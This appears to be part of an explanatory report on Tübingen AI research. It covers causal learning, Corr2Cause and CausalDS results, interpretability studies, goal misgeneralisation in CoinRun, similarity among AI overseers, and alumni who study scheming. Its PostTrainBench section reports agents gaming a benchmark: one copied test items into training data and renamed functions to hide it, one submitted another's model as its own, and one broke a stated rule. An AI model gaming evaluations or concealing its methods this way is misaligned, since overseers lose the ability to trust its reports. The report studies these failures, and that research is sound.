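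Researchers therefore look for extra information or assumptions that rule out the wrong solutions. A good example is a theorem by Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, who worked mainly at the University of Tübingen. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar codes to two related pictures, such as two versions of one photograph, and different codes to unrelated pictures. The theorem shows that the resulting code recovers the hidden factors, up to a rotation or reflection and a change of scale, under these assumptions:

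- the hidden factors are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere;
- the factors of two related pictures, *z* and *z′*, are close together in a particular way, with a probability proportional to e^(κ*z*·*z′*), where κ sets how close they tend to be;
- two different settings of the factors never give the same picture;
- training finds the best possible solution, with an unlimited supply of unrelated pictures for comparison.

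The proof has three steps. First, with enough unrelated pictures, minimising the training error amounts to matching the true distribution of related pairs. Second, a network that matches this distribution must preserve the angles between hidden factors. Third, a smooth map of a sphere that preserves all angles must be a rotation or a reflection.

These are strong assumptions, and nobody can check most of them on real photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues found in controlled experiments that the method still worked when the data severely violated some of them. But a rotation can still mix size with brightness. For certain other distributions, they proved that only the order and signs of the factors remain unknown. Neither result establishes which factor causes which.

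Differences between environments can also supply the missing information. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) uses the example of altitude and temperature, where the distribution of the cause varies between countries but the mechanism does not. It distinguishes this from cases where the mechanism varies and the distribution of the cause stays fixed.

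### Testing language models on cause and effect

Language models avoid part of this problem because text already names its variables, but they can still confuse correlation with causation. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test for this, Corr2Cause. Zhijing Jin and Schölkopf worked on it at MPI-IS, with colleagues in Switzerland, the United States and Hong Kong. The centre's federal grant partly funded the work, but no author listed the centre as an affiliation.

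Each question describes all the statistical relations among two to six variables, with no others involved, and the model has to judge whether a causal claim about them must be true. Suppose A correlates with B, B correlates with C, and A and C are independent. Only one causal graph fits, in which A and C both cause B, so "A directly causes B" is valid. If A and C instead correlate but become independent once B is known, three graphs fit. A may cause B, which causes C; C may cause B, which causes A; or B may cause both. The claim is then invalid because it holds in only one of the three. The variables are named with letters instead of real events so that a model can't answer from general knowledge.

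A program generated about 208,000 such questions, of which 1,162 formed the test set. Most of the claims are invalid, so a model that rejected every claim would be right 85% of the time. The main measure is therefore the F1 score, which would be zero for such a model. It combines the share of accepted claims that are valid with the share of valid claims that the model accepts.

The best of the 17 models tested in 2023 scored 33.4, not far above random guessing. Training on the questions raised one model's score to 94.7, but the model had learned the wording as a shortcut. Its score fell to 55.5 when the researchers reworded the claims and to 67.9 when they renamed the variables.

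Those scores are now out of date. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) repeated the test at Leiden University with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They gave the models the steps of a standard algorithm for finding causal graphs, either in one prompt or divided among four.

| Model | Year | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 20.4 |
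| GPT-4 | 2023 | 29.1 |
| BART MNLI, the best of 17 models | 2023 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, one prompt | 2025 | 64.6 |
| o3-mini, one prompt | 2025 | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, four prompts | 2025 | 79.8 |
| o3-mini, four prompts | 2025 | 83.8 |

Part of the gain came from the instructions, which gave the models the method. But the improvement since 2023 is too large for Corr2Cause to still be evidence that language models cannot do this kind of reasoning.

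*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026), a harder test from July 2026, supports the same conclusion. It gave models a short story, a table of imperfect measurements and the tools to write and run code. In one story, an unmeasured property of the soil affects both whether farmers irrigate and how much their fields erode. Some questions cannot be answered from the data, and the correct response is to abstain. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1% of the tasks with simple right or wrong answers, compared with 81.0% for GPT-5.5 and 78.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each run had only about 34 such tasks, and the results are not comparable with Corr2Cause scores. On numerical estimates, GPT-6 Astra had no clear lead, and the openly available GLM 5.3 did about as well.

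These results support a wider objection to the causal programme, that large models have made enormous progress without anyone building explicit causal structure into them. If a general-purpose model can learn to reason about interventions from enough text and practice, researchers may not need to solve the identifiability problem first.

The best argument in Schölkopf and colleagues' paper is that a model's success on data like its training data does not guarantee success under interventions, because an intervention changes the data. Their example is a web shop that recommends a laptop to somebody looking for a laptop rucksack. The two purchases are correlated, but the customer probably wants the rucksack because they already own a laptop. The recommendation is an intervention, and the correlation alone does not show what effect it will have.

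The reply is persuasive for image models. It fits the Tübingen experiments on CLIP, whose accuracy on drawings and paintings fell sharply when such pictures were missing from the training data. It is weaker for language models, because their training text includes many reports of what happened when somebody intervened and so records more than passive correlations. CausalDS also generates new scenarios, which makes it hard to attribute a score of 96% to memory. Explicit causal structure no longer looks necessary for solving causal problems in words and tables. It is still unclear whether a robot or a medical scanner needs it in an unfamiliar setting.

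### Predicting what a unit responds to

Even a model that generalises well may be impossible to understand. One popular way to look inside an image classifier is feature visualisation. A program starts with random noise and changes it step by step until it strongly activates one unit of the network. The resulting picture is supposed to show what the unit detects. These pictures can contain recognisable eyes, feathers or patterns, but for years nobody had measured how much people learned from them about the units.

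Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran an experiment at the University of Tübingen, described in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw reference pictures for a unit, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The references were either feature visualisations or ordinary photographs that produced an extreme response.

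People chose correctly 82% of the time with feature visualisations and 92% of the time with photographs, where guessing would give 50%. They were more confident with photographs and answered almost four seconds faster. The researchers had meant the photographs as a simple baseline for the more sophisticated method to beat.

The main experiment had only ten participants, but a second with 23 gave the same ranking. Experts did no better than lay people, and choosing units with especially clear visualisations made no significant difference. When people saw just one reference picture, accuracy fell to 65% for visualisations and 73% for photographs. The team had deliberately made the task easy by using photographs that produced extreme responses in the units, so the figures are closer to an upper limit than to typical performance.

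Both experiments used a single network from 2014. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the comparison to nine models and 767 units. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses online from over 1,900 people, and 76,000 of those responses passed every quality check. The models had 7 million to 89 million parameters and were trained on one million to 400 million images. The three researchers worked at MPI-IS and the university but also listed the centre as an affiliation, so this study counts as the centre's own.

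None of the newer models was easier to understand than the old one. People scored about 80% with photographs across the models, and feature visualisations were less helpful for every model. Visualisations worked better for a network trained to resist attack than for the ordinary version, which suggests that robustness makes a network slightly easier to explain.

A slightly harder task gave a more worrying result. For two of the models, the team replaced the photographs that drew the most extreme responses with ones from the 99th percentile, which still activate a unit more strongly than nearly all others. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and came close to guessing with feature visualisations. People had apparently learned what a unit responds to most, but rather little about how it normally behaves.

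The study has limits that matter more now than in 2023. Its largest model is very small by current standards, and it rests on the assumption that single units are the right thing to explain. If networks spread each feature over many units, as many researchers suspect, better methods might find interpretable structure that this experiment missed. The study is still good evidence that making networks larger and more accurate does not by itself make their individual units understandable.

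*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that someone who controls a network can make its feature visualisations display almost anything while the network classifies ordinary photographs much as before. An outside inspector who relied on the visualisations could therefore be badly misled. Roland Zimmermann and Wieland Brendel took part from MPI-IS and the centre, with colleagues from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto.

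Visualisations also gave cause for concern in networks that nobody had manipulated. A good visualisation of "cat" should activate much the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. But in the first two thirds of a standard network's layers, its activations were only about as similar to those from cat photographs as activations from photographs of other things were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

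A better-looking picture would not solve the problem, as the team's theorem shows. Suppose a unit's response lies between 0 and 1, and somebody knows one picture that produces 1 and another that produces 0. A guess of 0.5 for any other picture is wrong by at most 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no way of interpreting the two pictures can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For any prediction made from them, some other network has the same two extreme pictures and a response that differs from the prediction by at least 0.5 somewhere. The pictures also cannot guarantee a correct answer to the easier question of whether a response is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The exceptions include very simple functions, such as a straight line with one input.

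This result concerns guarantees, so it is compatible with the 82% that people achieved in the first experiment. Real networks are not the worst case, and their visualisations contain some information. Geirhos and colleagues recommended using visualisations to form ideas about a network but not to confirm those ideas, and always alongside other methods.

### Explanations from an interested party

Someone who is refused a loan wants to know the reason for that decision and cares little about single units in the model. Several methods provide such reasons after the decision, without examining the model's inner workings. LIME and SHAP estimate how much each piece of information, such as income or age, contributed. Counterfactual explanations describe a change that would have altered the result, for example that the applicant would have received the loan if their income had been €10,000 higher.

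Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck, Eric Raidl and Ulrike von Luxburg, all affiliated with the University of Tübingen, argued in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that these methods are unsuitable when the party giving the explanation has an interest in the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a rejected applicant to challenge its decision would rather give an explanation that is hard to dispute. They contrasted this with cooperative situations, such as a developer looking for errors or a company working with doctors on a diagnostic tool, where everybody benefits from the most informative explanation.

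The bank does not have to lie, because a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision. The explanation depends on the method and its settings, and can also change with the comparison group or the choice between two equally accurate models. On a medical dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions but could produce different explanations even where they agreed. On a German credit dataset with 20 pieces of information about each person, the team found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for every individual. All of these choices can be defended, so the bank can pick whichever suits it, and an outsider has no firm ground for objecting.

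Even an independent examiner does not need the bank's explanations. To check that they match the model at all, the examiner must be able to submit cases and see the decisions. Bordt and colleagues pointed out that with this access, the examiner can test directly whether the model discriminates.

The argument matters for European law, which is less definite about explanations than many people assume. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. It mentions a right to an explanation only in a recital, an introductory passage that is not as binding as the articles. The draft AI Act required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, but "users" meant organisations such as the bank, not the people affected by their decisions.

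Bordt and colleagues considered two readings of the draft. If the law required real explanations of high-risk systems, complicated models could not comply and organisations would have to use simpler ones, which might hinder innovation. If explanation was only one way to achieve transparency, regulators would do better to test the systems. The team asked legislators to settle the question before passing the Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 after further changes.

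Bordt and colleagues argue convincingly against using these explanations as proof of fairness. Their argument is less complete for the applicant refused the loan, who usually cannot query the model and may have no other information. A counterfactual explanation can be true even if the bank chose it for its own benefit, and the applicant may be able to act on it. Direct testing requires examiners with enough legal power, money and data. Bordt and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knew how much an examiner could establish just by submitting cases to the model, and they knew of no study of how simpler, interpretable models perform when their owner has something to hide.

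## How far do its research and its alumni address AI alignment?

Trustworthy machine learning is mainly about whether people can rely on a model for a particular task, while AI alignment is about what a system will try to achieve. Most of the Tübingen research before 2025 was about reliability.

### Where the two fields overlap

The European Commission's expert group on AI set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI in its 2019 ethics guidelines:

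- human agency and oversight;
- technical robustness and safety;
- privacy and data governance;
- transparency;
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness;
- societal and environmental well-being;
- accountability.

The Tübingen AI Center says it aims for robust, efficient and accountable systems. Those aims cover only part of this list, and the center's best-known papers are mainly about robustness and transparency.

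Alignment researchers divide their subject differently. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), the curriculum of an eight-week reading group, has separate units on outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment concerns the gap between the goal people intend and the goal they specify or reward. Inner alignment concerns whether a system trained on a goal ends up pursuing it.

Several of the European requirements, such as privacy, have no close counterpart in alignment, because a system could do exactly what its user wants and still invade somebody's privacy. A model could also pass every test of accuracy and fairness but pursue the wrong goal in a situation nobody tested. Human oversight matters in both fields, but the guidelines largely assume that a competent person can understand a system well enough to step in. Alignment researchers also have to plan for systems whose work people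 cannot check.

Robustness research arguably still bears on alignment. Training covers only some situations, so an aligned system must keep doing what people intend in situations it wasn't trained on. Robustness research studies why learned behaviour fails to carry over to new situations, which would be one of the ways alignment can fail.

Few people would dispute the first premise. The AI Safety and Alignment group that opened in Tübingen in 2025 studies how models generalise from their training data partly because this is "crucial for ensuring their steerability and alignment with societal values", according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The second premise is harder to apply to the older Tübingen experiments, which measured whether a classifier gave the right label and did not test for goals.

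### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested the argument in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using CoinRun, a video game in which a program generates each level. The agent starts on the left, must get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. The team trained it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

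The team then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This failure, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal, is known as goal misgeneralisation.

More tests on levels like the training ones would have missed this, because running to the right always led to the coin. The agent's score does fall on the changed levels, but a low score does not show whether an agent has become incompetent or is competently doing something else. Langosco and colleagues proposed a way to tell the difference. Let τ be a record of everything the agent did. They calculate two probabilities:

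- *p*(τ | agent), the average probability of that record across systems that each pursue some goal;
- *p*(τ | device), the average probability across systems that follow fixed rules without a goal.

If the reward is low but the first probability is higher, the agent is pursuing an unintended goal. The team tested this in a small grid world. The method gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour to an agent that walked to the goal's old position, but 6.7% to one that got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

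In further CoinRun tests, the team made the end wall passable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so its goal was closer to "move right" than to "reach the wall". But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them.

A sceptic could reply that this is only shortcut learning in an agent. The Tübingen network that told stars from moons by their position made a similar mistake, and Langosco and colleagues cite the shortcut paper to explain why an agent might learn a simpler substitute for the intended goal. The remedy, more varied training data, is also familiar. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which training with coins spread over the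 rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere.

The reply is convincing about the cause but less so about the consequences. A classifier that has learned a shortcut gives wrong answers, while an agent that has learned the wrong goal can use all its skill to pursue that goal. The remedy also depends on somebody noticing that two things always coincide in the training data, which is easy in a game with one coin but much harder for a general-purpose assistant. The experiment addresses only inner alignment, since the team had specified the reward correctly.

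Lee Sharkey, then at the University of Tübingen, conceived the coin demonstration and worked on it with colleagues elsewhere, including at Cambridge, Edinburgh and DeepMind. But none of them listed the Tübingen AI Center as an affiliation.

### What the older research left out

The image classifiers in the older experiments had no goals of their own that could conflict with their designers', and no reason to behave differently during a test. In research on adversarial examples, a person alters the input to fool the model. Researchers who study deception worry that the model itself may be the opponent, and that it may do well on a test because it has recognised the test. A higher score on RobustBench does not protect against that. The older work came closest to deception when it showed that someone who controls a network can fake its feature visualisations, though in that case a person is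 deceiving others, not the model.

The experiments also relied on people knowing the right answers. Almost anyone can check whether a picture shows a cat, but research on image classifiers offers little help with checking a long mathematical argument or a large computer program written by a more capable system.

### New groups and a course

Tübingen researchers have worked on these missing subjects much more since 2025. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Sahar Abdelnabi* lists 12 research groups, three of which have "safe" or "safety" in their names. Jonas Geiping's group combines research on safety and efficient learning. Maksym Andriushchenko's AI Safety and Alignment group started on 1 September 2025 and is especially interested in agents, which are language models that use tools and carry out long tasks on their own. It also evaluates advanced models and aims to inform the public about their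 risks.

Sahar Abdelnabi's group, COMPASS, followed on 1 October 2025. It works on agents that people can understand and steer, with an emphasis on security and on cooperation among agents. Abdelnabi came from Microsoft and had co-written the first paper to identify indirect prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page take control of a model that reads it. In 2026 Abdelnabi still led COMPASS and held posts at the ELLIS Institute and MPI-IS.

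The Tübingen AI Center announced in *New Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen* that Andriushchenko and Abdelnabi would also be affiliated with the centre and MPI-IS. The centre's move towards alignment therefore depends heavily on people the ELLIS Institute recruited.

Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping taught a master's course on AI safety at the university from April to July 2026. According to Geiping's *Teaching*, it covered adversarial robustness and interpretability alongside alignment and AI control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it works against its users. The course thus treated the first two, which are older subjects at Tübingen, as part of AI safety. It carried six credits, or about 180 hours of work. The University of Tübingen's *AI Safety* lists its frequency as "irregular", so it is not yet a fixed part of the teaching programme.

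### Models that judge and train other models

Developers increasingly use language models to grade other models' answers and label their training data. This could help people supervise systems whose work they cannot check themselves, but only if the overseeing model detects the other model's mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the two models tend to make the same mistakes. The Tübingen AI Center supported the study, and Bethge, Geiping and several other co-authors listed the Center as an affiliation.

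Two good models will often agree simply because both are right. Robert Geirhos and colleagues had introduced a measure called error consistency in 2020, which corrects for this when comparing image classifiers with people. Goel and colleagues kept its basic form:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

They changed how both kinds of agreement are calculated. Observed agreement is now the probability that the models would give the same answer if each picked one at random according to its own probabilities. Two different wrong answers count as disagreement, whereas error consistency treats them as agreement. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same ability would agree.

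Suppose two models each assign an average probability of 80% to the correct answer on questions with four options. By chance, both would choose the right answer 64% of the time and the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3), so they would agree 65.3% of the time. If they actually agree 74% of the time, κ is (0.74 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.25. A κ of 0 would mean they agree no more than unrelated models, and the maximum is 1.

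To study how models judge one another, the team asked 39 models 8,707 difficult questions in both multiple-choice and free-text form. It used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar the models were. Nine judge models then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the solutions. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this reflects ability, since weaker models resemble a capable judge less, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the team controlled for accuracy.

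In one case, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, compared with 67% for Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice questions, with 51% against 41%. Goel and colleagues compare this to recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves. A simpler explanation may be that a judge relying on its own knowledge will accept any mistake it would have made itself. In either case, a judge from another company does not guarantee an independent assessment.

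For training, the team had small models supervise larger ones, a common laboratory substitute for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Four models with one to three billion parameters labelled data for three models with seven to nine billion, on 15 language tasks. Learning from these imperfect labels raised the larger models' average accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%. The small models, which had already been trained on the tasks, scored 79.2%.

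The gains were bigger where the two models had made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 once the team controlled for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student. Weak supervision worked largely by bringing out what the stronger model already knew, as an earlier explanation held, but the students also picked up new knowledge. They correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and that even a student trained on correct answers got wrong.

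Both experiments suggest that an overseer should differ from the model it oversees. But Goel and colleagues also found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar errors, even though each was compared only with models of similar ability from other developers. If this trend continues, AI overseers will be more likely to miss the mistakes of the models they oversee, just as people come to rely more on AI oversight.

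The results are correlations, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without changing its abilities. They also come from multiple-choice questions and from models far weaker than today's. Still, the study addresses a central problem in alignment with a measure that grew out of Tübingen's vision research. That is better evidence of a link between the two fields than a general claim that robustness research is relevant to alignment.

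### Agents that train models

Developers do much of their safety work on a language model during post-training, the later phase of its training. An AI agent that could do post-training alone would help determine how later models behave. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) measured how close agents were to being able to do this. Its two lead researchers, Rank and Bhatnagar, listed the Tübingen AI Center as an affiliation, as did their colleagues Bethge and Andriushchenko.

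Each agent received a small untrained model, one graphics processor, internet access and ten hours to raise the model's score on one test. The experiment used four models and seven tests in subjects such as mathematics, programming and health advice. The agents got no starter code or training data. The rules prohibited training on test questions, altering the evaluation or submitting a different model. If another language model detected cheating, the run received the untrained model's score.

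Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with a weighted average of 23.2%, against 51.1% for the developers' own finished versions of the same small models. Untrained models scored 7.5%, but they reached 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples, so much of the agents' apparent progress may have come from teaching the models to follow instructions and format answers. On narrow tasks, the agents could beat the developers. One trained a Google model to 89% on a test of using software tools, compared with 67% for Google's own version, which also had to be good at many other things.

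Later agents have come much closer to the official versions, as the November 2026 results in *TrainExplorer* (2026) show.

| Results | Untrained | Trained by an agent | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026, four models | 7.5% | 23.2% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 51.1% |
| November 2026, Qwen3-4B only | 4.5% | 30.8% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 44.8% |
| November 2026, Qwen3-4B only | 4.5% | 36.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 44.8% |

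GPT-5.6 Sol closed about 79% of the gap between the untrained and official versions, up from 36% for Opus 4.6. The later figures come from only one of the four models, so the comparison is rough, but the improvement is large.

The agents' rule-breaking matters more for alignment. An audit by a language model flagged 23 cases of contaminated training data from five agents, including 12 in Opus 4.6's 84 runs. In one case, Opus 4.6 copied test problems into the training data and added "_custom" to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. Another agent, Kimi K2.5, submitted the developer's finished model as its own work after several failed attempts at training.

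Early in one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's service. More than four hours later, after repeated failures, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the text still available to the agent. That would make the violation more a failure of memory than of obedience, but it does not explain the renamed functions.

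These cases are specification gaming, a standard topic in outer alignment, in which a system raises its score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. Here it arose without anyone trying to provoke it. Rank and colleagues also suggest that more capable agents break rules more often, since Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most violations, but their data do not establish this. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score, 21.6%, and no violations, and the automated audit may have missed some violations or flagged innocent cases.

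Several research teams have built systems to raise agents' scores on PostTrainBench, according to *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), which is itself part of a project to train models to do post-training. The benchmark was intended partly for studying the risks of automated AI research, and it is now helping people to automate that research. Developers have strong commercial reasons to do this anyway, so the benchmark's effect on the pace of progress is probably small.

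Bethge co-wrote both studies, which give some indication of how one of the centre's directors sees AI risk. In the first, he and his co-authors warn of correlated failures in AI oversight, and in the second they call for robust oversight before agents can automate post-training more broadly. A joint paper is weaker evidence of a personal view than a speech or an interview, and so is Schölkopf's role as a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report.

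### Three alumni who work on scheming

Three researchers with Tübingen doctorates now work on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues a goal that its developers or users did not intend. In experiments, leading language models have sometimes behaved this way when the test scenario gave them a motive and an opportunity.

Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research in May 2023 and runs it. The organisation specialises in the risks of scheming. Hobbhahn took two bachelor's degrees and a master's in Tübingen before starting a doctorate with Philipp Hennig in 2020. Alexander Meinke, who developed guarantees for out-of-distribution detection in Matthias Hein's group, also joined Apollo. Roland Zimmermann, who worked with Wieland Brendel on interpretability and robustness, is now in Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team. According to MATS's *Roland Zimmermann*, he currently tests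 for deceptive alignment and scheming and works on ways to reduce them.

"I learned many of the foundations for my current work in Tuebingen," Hobbhahn said in the Tübingen AI Center's *Meet our Alumnus*. But Hobbhahn's training in AI safety came mostly from elsewhere. The doctorate was about making Bayesian machine learning, which represents a model's uncertainty as probabilities, fast enough for large models. Hobbhahn's CV lists research on deceptive alignment under Evan Hubinger in the SERI MATS programme and a project at AI Safety Camp, which brings newcomers together to work on safety research.

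Hobbhahn had an outside grant for this work. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn* records a $30,103 stipend from July 2022 for nine months of independent safety research alongside the doctorate. The fund's team made the grant while working for the Long-Term Future Fund, which also supported Sharkey's part in the coin experiment. AI Safety Camp had brought that experiment's team together too. Both Tübingen researchers did their alignment work with outside money and through an outside network.

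The connection is closer for Meinke and Zimmermann. Meinke's thesis, *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Classifiers* (2023), is about classifiers that can detect when their predictions are unreliable. His later publications, listed in ML Anthology's *Meinke, Alexander*, address situational awareness, a language model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. This matters for scheming because a model that can detect a test could behave well only during it. Zimmermann helped show that feature visualisations can mislead people inspecting a model, and scheming similarly makes it hard to know how far to trust a model's visible behaviour.

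Andriushchenko, who studied in Tübingen for part of a master's degree, also moved from robustness to alignment. Andriushchenko worked with Hein on overconfident networks in 2018 and on RobustBench in 2020, completed a doctorate at EPFL in Lausanne, and did safety work with organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, before returning in 2025 to lead the alignment group.

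Tübingen therefore influenced these careers mainly through technical training and, for some of them, through research on how models fail. Hobbhahn and Meinke had finished their doctoral research by 2023, two years before Andriushchenko's and Abdelnabi's groups opened, so those groups cannot have drawn them into AI safety. A few prominent careers cannot show what share of Tübingen's graduates go into AI safety, or whether that share is higher than at other universities of similar strength.
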